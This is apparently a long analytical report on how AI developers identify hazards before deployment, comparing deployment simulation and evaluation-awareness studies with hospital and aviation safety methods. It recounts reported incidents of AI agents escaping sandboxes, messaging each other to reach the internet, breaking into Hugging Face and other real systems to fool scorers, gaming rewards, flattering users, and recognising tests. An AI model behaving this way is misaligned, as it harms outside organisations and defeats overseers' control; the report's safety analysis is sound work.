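A grader needs a description of what a lie about tools looks like before it can estimate how often a model tells one. Finding a misbehaviour that nobody has named yet is closer to hazard identification, and the only evidence that deployment simulation can do this is a single case.

That case is calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and their audit revealed this one only in hindsight.

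One success is very little evidence, like the single accident in the nuclear industry's blind test. Calculator hacking was also relatively easy to find because, according to OpenAI, it was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call their result limited evidence.

An unrealistic test environment can hide a new misbehaviour as well as distort the rate of a known one, as the later forecast illustrates. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, 200,000 simulated replies would have contained about 70 cases at the real rate. At the rate the simulation produced, they would have contained only three or four, which the audit could easily have missed.

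The team also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misalignment. It had predicted that no new kind would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. At that rate the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and the team assumed that the audit always detects anything that appears at least ten times. That is a strong assumption for an audit that looks for things nobody has described. If the same kind of audit checks the replies before release and the conversations after it, it could miss the same problems both times. Planting invented misbehaviours in the replies and counting how many the audit finds would help test the assumption.

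### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine every kind of pre-release test. Williams and colleagues measured it with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

The most direct measure had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a complete record and judge whether it came from a test or from real use. Depending on the kind of traditional test, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. The clues were mostly obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

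A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly considered that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from alignment tests and 0.018 percent of real conversations. It reasoned about how somebody might be grading or overseeing it, which the team calls metagaming, in 62 to 76 percent of the test samples and 0.12 percent of real conversations. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

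Researchers outside OpenAI have also found that models can recognise when they are being tested. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about grading in 48 percent of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 percent. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than in use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that test awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent between an early and a late stage of one model's training.

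A model might notice a test and act as it would have anyway, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Experiments that alter this awareness provide better evidence. Hobbhahn also reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when awareness was removed and less common when it was added. OpenAI accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

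The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies for models recognising that they are being tested: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests during training, and suppressing the awareness directly. Deployment simulation is an example of the first. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes an attempt at suppression. The researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are notes in program code about the kind of data a variable holds, only when it believed it was being tested. They then altered its internal activity while it ran, and it behaved as if it were in use. The result is promising, but the researchers had created the habit themselves and knew what to look for.

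Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internal workings of Anthropic's model Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without writing about it. The same post reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, named evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of another model, Opus 4.6. If models often recognise tests without writing about it, the low rates of written awareness in simulated conversations are less reassuring. The 5.1 percent figure is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote while working.

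Most realistic conversations have low stakes, so they rarely show what a model would do when the stakes are high. A model that would copy itself to another server if it could will rarely have the chance during an ordinary task, such as helping someone with a cover letter. Testers have to construct that situation, which makes it more likely to look like a test. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as a complement to red teaming, not a replacement.

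### Agents that use tools

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 concerned chat. In a single task, an AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as opening files, running programs and sending network requests. Each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment, which usually can't be recreated exactly. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be realistic, but it might leak data or damage something, and these are the harms the test is supposed to predict.

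Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, so the test concerned internal deployment. The simulator had access to the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. An AI judge was then shown a real and a simulated ending for the same task and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had them, which is about what guessing would give.

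This result is impressive, but the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, and a different judge might notice clues that this one missed. A more useful check compared GPT-5.4's rates of misaligned behaviour in simulated and real tasks, and found them close. The simulation predicted more misaligned behaviour in most categories for its successor, GPT-5.5, but the paper gives no real rates for that model, so the prediction remains unchecked.

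OpenAI has kept using the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it again estimated rates of disallowed content from conversations resembling real use. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This prediction needs to be checked against real use, as GPT-5.4's was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

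### Forecasting rarer behaviour

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. When people send a model billions of messages, harmful failures too rare for the simulation to detect could still occur many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the risk of rare failures from a small test by measuring how close the model comes to failing.

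If a model refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas, an ordinary test records a pass. But a model's answers vary, and the same prompt might produce the instructions once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n:

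−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose that one prompt in ten has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million (10^−8), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, while n has grown a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000. The formula predicts that the exponent will halve again, to 2, when n reaches 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would then produce the instructions about once in 100 attempts, even though a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would very probably have found nothing.

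In the main experiment, another AI model wrote prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86 percent of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 percent. Their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. A tenfold error is large, but a forecast within that range is still far more informative than knowing only that the model passed every test.

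However, the "deployment" in this study was only a larger sample of the same artificial prompts, and no forecast went beyond a thousandfold increase. In most of the experiments, the researchers also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of every harmful answer. They did not study what happens when users change what they ask, as people trying to misuse a model will. The study is therefore good evidence that testers can extrapolate from a small number of prompts to a large one, but not that they can predict behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues tested realism but could not measure rare events. Applying the formula to replayed conversations might provide some realism and some ability to predict rare events, but those predictions would also need checking against production.

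### Checks from outside OpenAI

Williams and colleagues work for the company whose models they tested, and the company benefits if people believe it can predict how its models will behave. They also chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions and had sole access to the conversations. Their openness about the failed comparison and the corrections makes the paper more credible, but it does not replace a test of the method by another laboratory on its own models.

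No other AI laboratory appears to have published such a replication. The closest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the bank has caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setup this way. Nubank finds the simulations useful for deciding what to fix, but it does not claim that they reproduce real use accurately, and it still relies on live evaluation to decide what to deploy.

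Outsiders can run part of OpenAI's test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers used the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies. Forecasts from these replies were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent.

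Conversations two or three years old predict a model's behaviour surprisingly well. Apparently, how often a model produces hate or invents facts depends more on the model than on what people ask that month, at least for categories that OpenAI already knew to track. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but not having it made only a modest difference. For misaligned behaviour, the average error was a factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, and chance could explain the gap.

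An auditor could therefore make a rough forecast for any company's chatbot if the company gave the auditor access to the model before release. Checking the forecast would be harder, because only the company can count what happens in its users' conversations.

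## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and the phase in which they arose

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 because it had already decided which kinds of misbehaviour to count. About a year earlier, it had released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with a fault that none of its launch tests measured. In the more serious incidents that followed in 2026, the harm came before any public release.

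For each incident, it helps to know in which lifecycle phase the harm arose, whether anyone had identified the hazard beforehand, and what detected the harm. Most of this information comes from the companies themselves.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the launch:

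| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly about malicious users, with no launch test for sycophancy |

OpenAI already knew about the hazard of sycophancy. Staff had discussed it in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for its models discourage it, and researchers were studying the related problem of emotional reliance. But no launch test covered sycophancy, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. Some of the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because the test results were good, despite these testers' unease, and later called that decision wrong.

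The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem. One of its measures was how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI had used the same kind of clicks as a reward when training the update. People often like a model that agrees with them, so training could encourage flattery, which would then appear as an improvement in the trial results.

OpenAI also suspects that the fault came from a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. An FMEA that considers one failure at a time could also miss faults that arise only in combination.

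The harm arose during operation, and ordinary use revealed it. OpenAI watched users' feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Some of the danger came from a change in how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI says people were asking it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and flattery matters more when someone asks about leaving a marriage than when they ask about a spreadsheet. But the model was already prone to flattery before launch, and a test could probably have found it then. This is mainly a case of people identifying a hazard and not following it up.

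### A long-running model inside OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes problems with an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, then paused access when the model did things that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

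In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only to the company's internal chat. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when their restricted environment blocked them, but this model spent about an hour finding a way out and then followed the benchmark's instructions instead.

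OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen the method. Six successive record-breaking entries to the benchmark cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. Nobody was harmed, but a model that only OpenAI's staff could use had affected people outside the company in a way that OpenAI could not reverse.

OpenAI calls these failures novel, which is fair if an entry on a hazard list has to describe the particular behaviour. But an FMEA team would surely have listed "the restricted environment fails to contain the model". The evaluations missed the problem partly because they were designed for shorter tasks. A model that keeps trying for hours has more chances to do something nobody wants, and each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

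The evaluations failed to predict what would happen in internal deployment. Internal deployment then served as a test for any later release, because staff were watching and could stop the model. Whether this counts as a success for testing therefore depends on which deployment is meant. OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and restored limited access. It also replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Because the replay used known failures, it provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would catch new ones.

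### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff found evidence that AI agents running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it runs them with some of the usual safeguards off. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but many found a way to exchange messages and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research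 model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Somebody had thought of the hazard. In its technical report, OpenAI lists uncontrolled network activity and contact with prohibited destinations among the risks that the restricted environment was designed to address. OpenAI also had several warnings:

- In May, during training, agents began leaving messages for each other. By late that month an internal team had seen some of this, along with forbidden internet access.
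- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff investigated the next day and found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They made repairs, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.
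- On 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new way to exchange messages.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether any of OpenAI's own data was affected.
- On 19 July another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. Staff connected it with the break-in the following day.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The managers who dealt with the July outage did not know how important the agents' messages were, although another team had seen such messages in May. A better list of hazards before the evaluation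 would not have fixed this communication problem.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives looking up solutions online to cheat as a primary reason, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for a hazard list because a team worried about stolen answers would protect the answers and might leave the scorer exposed.

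Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a great deal to the incident. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Anyone could have counted them beforehand, but seeing them as a safety hazard would have taken some imagination.

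OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI had since used the incident to improve its monitoring. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the staff on call had let the evaluation continue.

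The independent evidence covers only part of this history. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The agreed scope excluded the earlier events in training and OpenAI's own investigation. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI. That account is probably reliable, if perhaps incomplete, because a company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes.

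### Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the reviewers had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems.

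Irregular, an outside company, built the tests, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and they attacked real systems. In the most elaborate case, the model Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. The affected organisations had not noticed the attacks.

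Anthropic first dated the earliest of these incidents to April, but later found a fourth, from January, in transcripts its search had missed. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing and found no other incidents as severe. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote in a letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair for the months before July. Anthropic has since built monitors that reliably detect such behaviour in its own tests.

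In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models said they believed everything was simulated. After closer study, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It had reported milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards, one of which described an earlier model, Mythos Preview, searching for users' credentials.

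The hazard had been documented, but Anthropic says its audits before release did not show how severe it was. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

Afterwards it built a simulated one and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. At a rate of 82 percent, two runs would have had a 97 percent chance of revealing the problem, so rarity doesn't explain why nobody found it. But those rates are probably too high, because an automated tester kept trying to provoke the models, and its designers knew from the real incidents what to provoke. Whenever a model did serious harm, it also claimed that at least part of the situation was fake. That was true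 in this exercise, so it's hard to predict what the model would do in a real situation.

Anthropic had been looking for security weaknesses at the time. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That work overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments, much as the workshops at the London anticoagulation service overlooked other organisations. It was also natural to assume that a test with fictional targets could not hurt anyone real.

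Closing the internet connection would have prevented these four incidents, but it wouldn't have removed the underlying hazard. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### Starting the clock before release

The incidents differ in where the harm arose and also in how long it took anyone to notice:

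| Incident | Phase in which it arose | Hazard named beforehand? | What detected it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Operation | Yes, but no launch test measured it | Users' feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | About three days |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal testing and use | Only in general terms | Monitoring of internal use | Not published |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Testing, after warnings in training | Yes | Hugging Face, then an alert at OpenAI | Up to five days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
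| Breaches in Anthropic's evaluations | Testing | Yes, in milder forms | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about seven months |

An analysis that begins at public release would include only the first of these. The foreseen share has the same limitation, since it counts only incidents reported in operation. A developer that anticipated every problem its customers reported would have a foreseen share of 100 percent, even if its unreleased models were breaking into other companies' computers.

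An AI model under test may be able to reach the same internet as a released one, whereas an infusion pump on a test bench can't reach a patient. In some ways testing a model is more dangerous than releasing it, because developers often turn safeguards off to measure what it can do, give it tasks that may be impossible, and repeat them thousands of times. OpenAI later found that giving its models ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Testing can be hazardous in older industries too, as when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test.

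A hazard list for an AI model should cover training, testing and internal use separately, and identify who is at risk in each phase. For testing, it would include the test environment, its suppliers, and any outsider whose systems the model could reach. The list would have to be written before training starts, because the agents at OpenAI first exchanged messages during training runs in May.

Release brings many more observers. A huge number of people were talking to the flattering version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI knew within a weekend that something was wrong. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and the breaches went unnoticed for months. But flattery is much easier to notice than a break-in, so the difference in delay may be due as much to the kind of harm as to the phase in which it arose.

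### Risks that developers caught in time

Developers sometimes detect a serious risk before it reaches the public. OpenAI, for example, found the problems by monitoring its long-running model while only a limited group of its own staff had access.

Developers can catch problems even earlier. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was learning to game its rewards. For example, it had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks so the model would not relearn the habit.

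In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for faults such as rewards that a model could game, and put them back only after fixing them. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on tasks that encourage cheating. In a simplified simulation, that model attacked Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models that Anthropic tested did so. Removing faulty tasks may therefore have prevented worse incidents, although human reviewers had dismissed some real faults as false alarms.

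These cases are good evidence that checks before release are not mostly for show, but weaker evidence that developers can foresee new kinds of risk. Anthropic had been building tools to catch models gaming their rewards since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to do this it had noticed only late in training. It is also impossible to know how much harm Mythos Preview would have done if Anthropic had kept the three days of training.

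### Why publicised incidents give no detection rate

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of an AI incident database with earlier risk assessments or system cards, as hospitals have done with FMEA. There is therefore no AI figure comparable to the hospitals' two thirds.

The current databases would be a poor starting point. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, with a summary written by AI. It counts three organisations and dates the events to between April and July 2026, so a researcher relying on it would miss the January incident, which Anthropic disclosed later. The entry attributes the access to misconfigured test environments, but Anthropic now puts much of the blame on the models' reasoning and recklessness, so somebody matching the entry to a system card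 would probably look under the wrong hazard.

Matching incidents to hazards identified before deployment would be difficult even with perfect records. Anthropic says that its four incidents involved no fundamentally new kind of failure, so it could be said to have foreseen all four in its system cards. If a match must also include severity, it could be said to have foreseen none, because its audits gave no warning of anything so severe.

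Collecting more publicised incidents still wouldn't give a detection rate, because news reports, like accident reports, leave out most of the hazards that people caught in time. Suppose one developer finds 95 of its model's 100 hazards before release and another finds only 50. If two of the missed hazards at each company become public, the companies will look identical from outside.

Whether an incident becomes public also depends on whether companies search for incidents and disclose them. Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and found the fourth while collecting transcripts for METR. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report, so counting incidents would make the companies that search most carefully look less safe.

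Even a well-documented incident may give a misleading picture of the model involved, because a single transcript can record an unusual outcome. In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When researchers later replayed that moment many times, the same model stopped in only about 5.5 percent of attempts.

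Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts comes closer to providing the data for a detection rate, because Anthropic searched a defined set of records instead of waiting for complaints. But it counted only incidents at least as severe as the four already known, and relied on another Claude model to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had flagged. To calculate a detection rate, Anthropic would also have to publish the hazards it had listed before those runs began, including the ones that never caused an incident.

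## Repeating hazard identification during operation

Anthropic searched its old transcripts because another company had disclosed a break-in. Safety engineers usually recommend repeating the hazard analysis more regularly, on a schedule and after every significant change, for as long as the system is in use. A second analysis could reveal hazards that the first team missed or that have appeared since. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence about how many new hazards a second analysis finds.

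### Second analyses in hospitals

Like the Wisconsin hospital, a Spanish children's intensive care unit analysed its smart pumps twice. *Risks in the Implementation and Use of Smart Pumps* (Manrique-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Galindo and colleagues, 2014) describes the FMEA, which the unit carried out before it introduced the pumps and again 18 months later. Two paediatricians, two pharmacists and the nurse manager examined how staff set up the pumps' drug library (the stored dose limits), used the pumps on patients, and analysed the data the pumps recorded. The unit then arranged regular reviews of the library, wrote supporting documents and added a training profile, so that staff could tell alarms caused by real programming errors from those caused by incorrect use of the system.

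By the second analysis, each risk point had become less likely to occur and more likely to be noticed. This is useful, but it concerns known risks. Lowering the score of every listed failure doesn't necessarily mean the team found any that were missing from the list.

A team that repeats hazard identification during operation has better evidence than the team that did it before launch. *Impact of implementing smart infusion pumps in a pediatric intensive care unit* reports that the pumps intercepted 92 programming errors, about 97 percent of which were doses or rates above the drug library's hard limits. Before launch, a team can only guess how often nurses make such errors. But a pump records only what it can sense, so its log would probably have shown nothing unusual while nitroglycerin ran through the paused pump in Wisconsin.

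Other hospitals have published before-and-after scores, mostly for failures they had already listed. In *Implementation of an FMEA-guided quality-improvement workflow is associated with improved setup accuracy*, the median score of 11 high-risk failures in lung radiotherapy fell from 177.5 to 39. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis combined with bundled management measures* covers six failures that could spread infection in intensive care. The score for poor hand hygiene fell from 125 to 90, and the score for failing to check promptly whether cleaning had worked fell from 80 to 20. In *Proactive risk assessment and nursing risk management in chemotherapy drugs*, nurses rescored two errors after three months, lowering one score from 27 to 4 and the other from 24 to 3. The same nurses had given the original scores and knew that the hospital had acted on them.

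The lung study gives a low p-value of 0.003, but its statistical test uses only the direction of each change and its rank by size. With 11 pairs of scores, the test gives this p-value whenever all 11 go down, even if each falls by only a few points.

Priorities can also change with the scoring method, even when the danger stays the same. *Development and clinical implementation of a digital system for risk assessments* describes a radiotherapy team that ranked the same failures by two scoring methods. In one of the team's two assessments, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.49, where 1 would mean an identical order.

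Few hospitals check the new scores against incidents. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of 18 studies in children's hospitals, found that ten had evaluated their improvements, mostly by audit. Only one used the number and type of incident reports. Four recalculated the risk scores after making changes, and another calculated new scores by assuming its countermeasures were in place.

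The clearest evidence that repeating an analysis can identify more hazards comes from reports of things that had already gone wrong. In Erlangen, reports from the new screens added 16 failure modes to the original 23. In *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers*, 20 reported events at one site yielded 18 failure modes. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing hospitals that repeat their FMEA on a schedule with hospitals that don't, based on how many new hazards each group finds before an incident reveals them.

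The interval between analyses matters too. Suppose that new hazards appear at random times, the team repeats its analysis every T months, and each repetition has a probability d of finding any given hazard. A hazard waits T/2 months on average for the first review, then another T months for every review that misses it:

Average time unnoticed = T × (1/d − 1/2)

If reviews take place every 18 months and each has a 70 percent chance of finding a given hazard, a hazard that appears between reviews goes unnoticed for nearly 17 months on average, unless an incident reveals it first. Finding every hazard at the first review would cut the average to nine months. Keeping the 70 percent detection rate but reviewing every nine months would cut it to just over eight, so doubling the frequency helps slightly more than perfecting the method. This calculation assumes that a review is equally likely to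 find a hazard whether or not earlier reviews missed it. If the same people work from the same diagram, they may overlook the same hazard every time.

### Writing down assumptions and checking them

A complete analysis every few months would be expensive, so Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions behind the last one. She calls the measurements leading indicators, because they should change before an accident happens. In the earlier example of two flight directors that the crew should switch off together, the method would work roughly as follows:

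1. The analysts write down the assumption next to the conclusion that depends on it.
2. They add measures that help to keep it true, such as a line in the checklist, and others that limit the harm if it fails, such as a low-speed warning.
3. They name events that will trigger a new analysis, such as a different training course.
4. They choose a check for changes that nobody plans. The airline could use flight recordings to count the approaches on which one director stayed on.
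5. They decide in advance who will receive the results and what that person must do if the assumption has failed.

In a 2019 MIT thesis, Diogo Castilho adapted STPA for use during operations and called the method Active STPA. Safety staff compare what happens in service with the scenarios in the existing analysis. If a scenario already covers an event, a control or an assumption has probably failed. If no scenario covers it, the analysts extend the analysis.

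Both methods are practical enough to use, but no trial seems to have shown that either finds hazards earlier than ordinary incident reporting. They could also produce many false alarms. If an airline checks 200 assumptions every month and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, staff will investigate about 24 false alarms a year. If three assumptions fail in that year, about eight out of nine alarms will be false, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

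Warnings during operation can also come too late to prevent an accident. The first known sign in airline service that Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond to MCAS came the evening before the Lion Air crash.

Some assumptions would be easy to check if someone listed them. For example, a small program that regularly tried to open an outside website from inside Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would have shown within minutes that the tests had internet access.

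### Safety cases that change with field data

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Under UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, developers should test the claims in this argument with safety performance indicators. Suppose a company claims that its software loses track of a nearby pedestrian no more than once in 10,000 encounters. If the cars' records show one loss in 2,000 encounters, the claim is false, and the company has to change the software or the argument even though nobody has been hurt.

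ISO 21448 is an international standard about cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, because the design can't cope with a situation. It sorts driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to shrink the group of unknown hazardous situations, first by testing and then by monitoring cars in use. Nobody can count this group directly, but the Good–Turing estimate, a formula from statistics, gives some idea of how much remains to be found:

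Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of surprises

If the records contain 400 surprises, and 20 kinds have occurred only once, about one in 20 of the next surprises will be of a new kind. A company could watch this figure fall as its list becomes more complete. The estimate holds only while the cars, roads and software stay the same, so a major software update would make it unreliable.

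These standards describe what a careful developer should do, but no published trial seems to show that companies find hazards sooner by following them or by using Leveson's indicators. Indicators are still better than a safety case that nobody opens after approval, because they specify beforehand what evidence would prove the argument wrong. For the Boeing 787's battery, a rule to reconsider the predicted venting rate after the first event would have applied nine days before the second.

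### European law on monitoring after sale

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and to report serious incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, these duties became applicable on 2 August 2026. But a law of July 2026, whose official text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed most of the other duties for such systems:

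| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents |
| 2 September 2027 | The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Risk management and documentation for listed uses, such as hiring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Risk management and documentation for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
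| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the 2028 date as a delay of one year.

The postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk and the one that requires providers to reassess risks using monitoring data. Until December 2027 at the earliest, a provider may therefore have to collect data without having to reconsider its hazard list. Lawyers could also dispute whether the duty to collect data has any effect before the definition of high-risk applies.

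The Act leaves a larger gap for older systems. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, unless public authorities are meant to use it. But a system can become dangerous without a design change. For example, a model that a private company uses to screen job applicants could become less accurate as people learn to tailor their applications to it.

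### What AI companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 percent, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34 percent.

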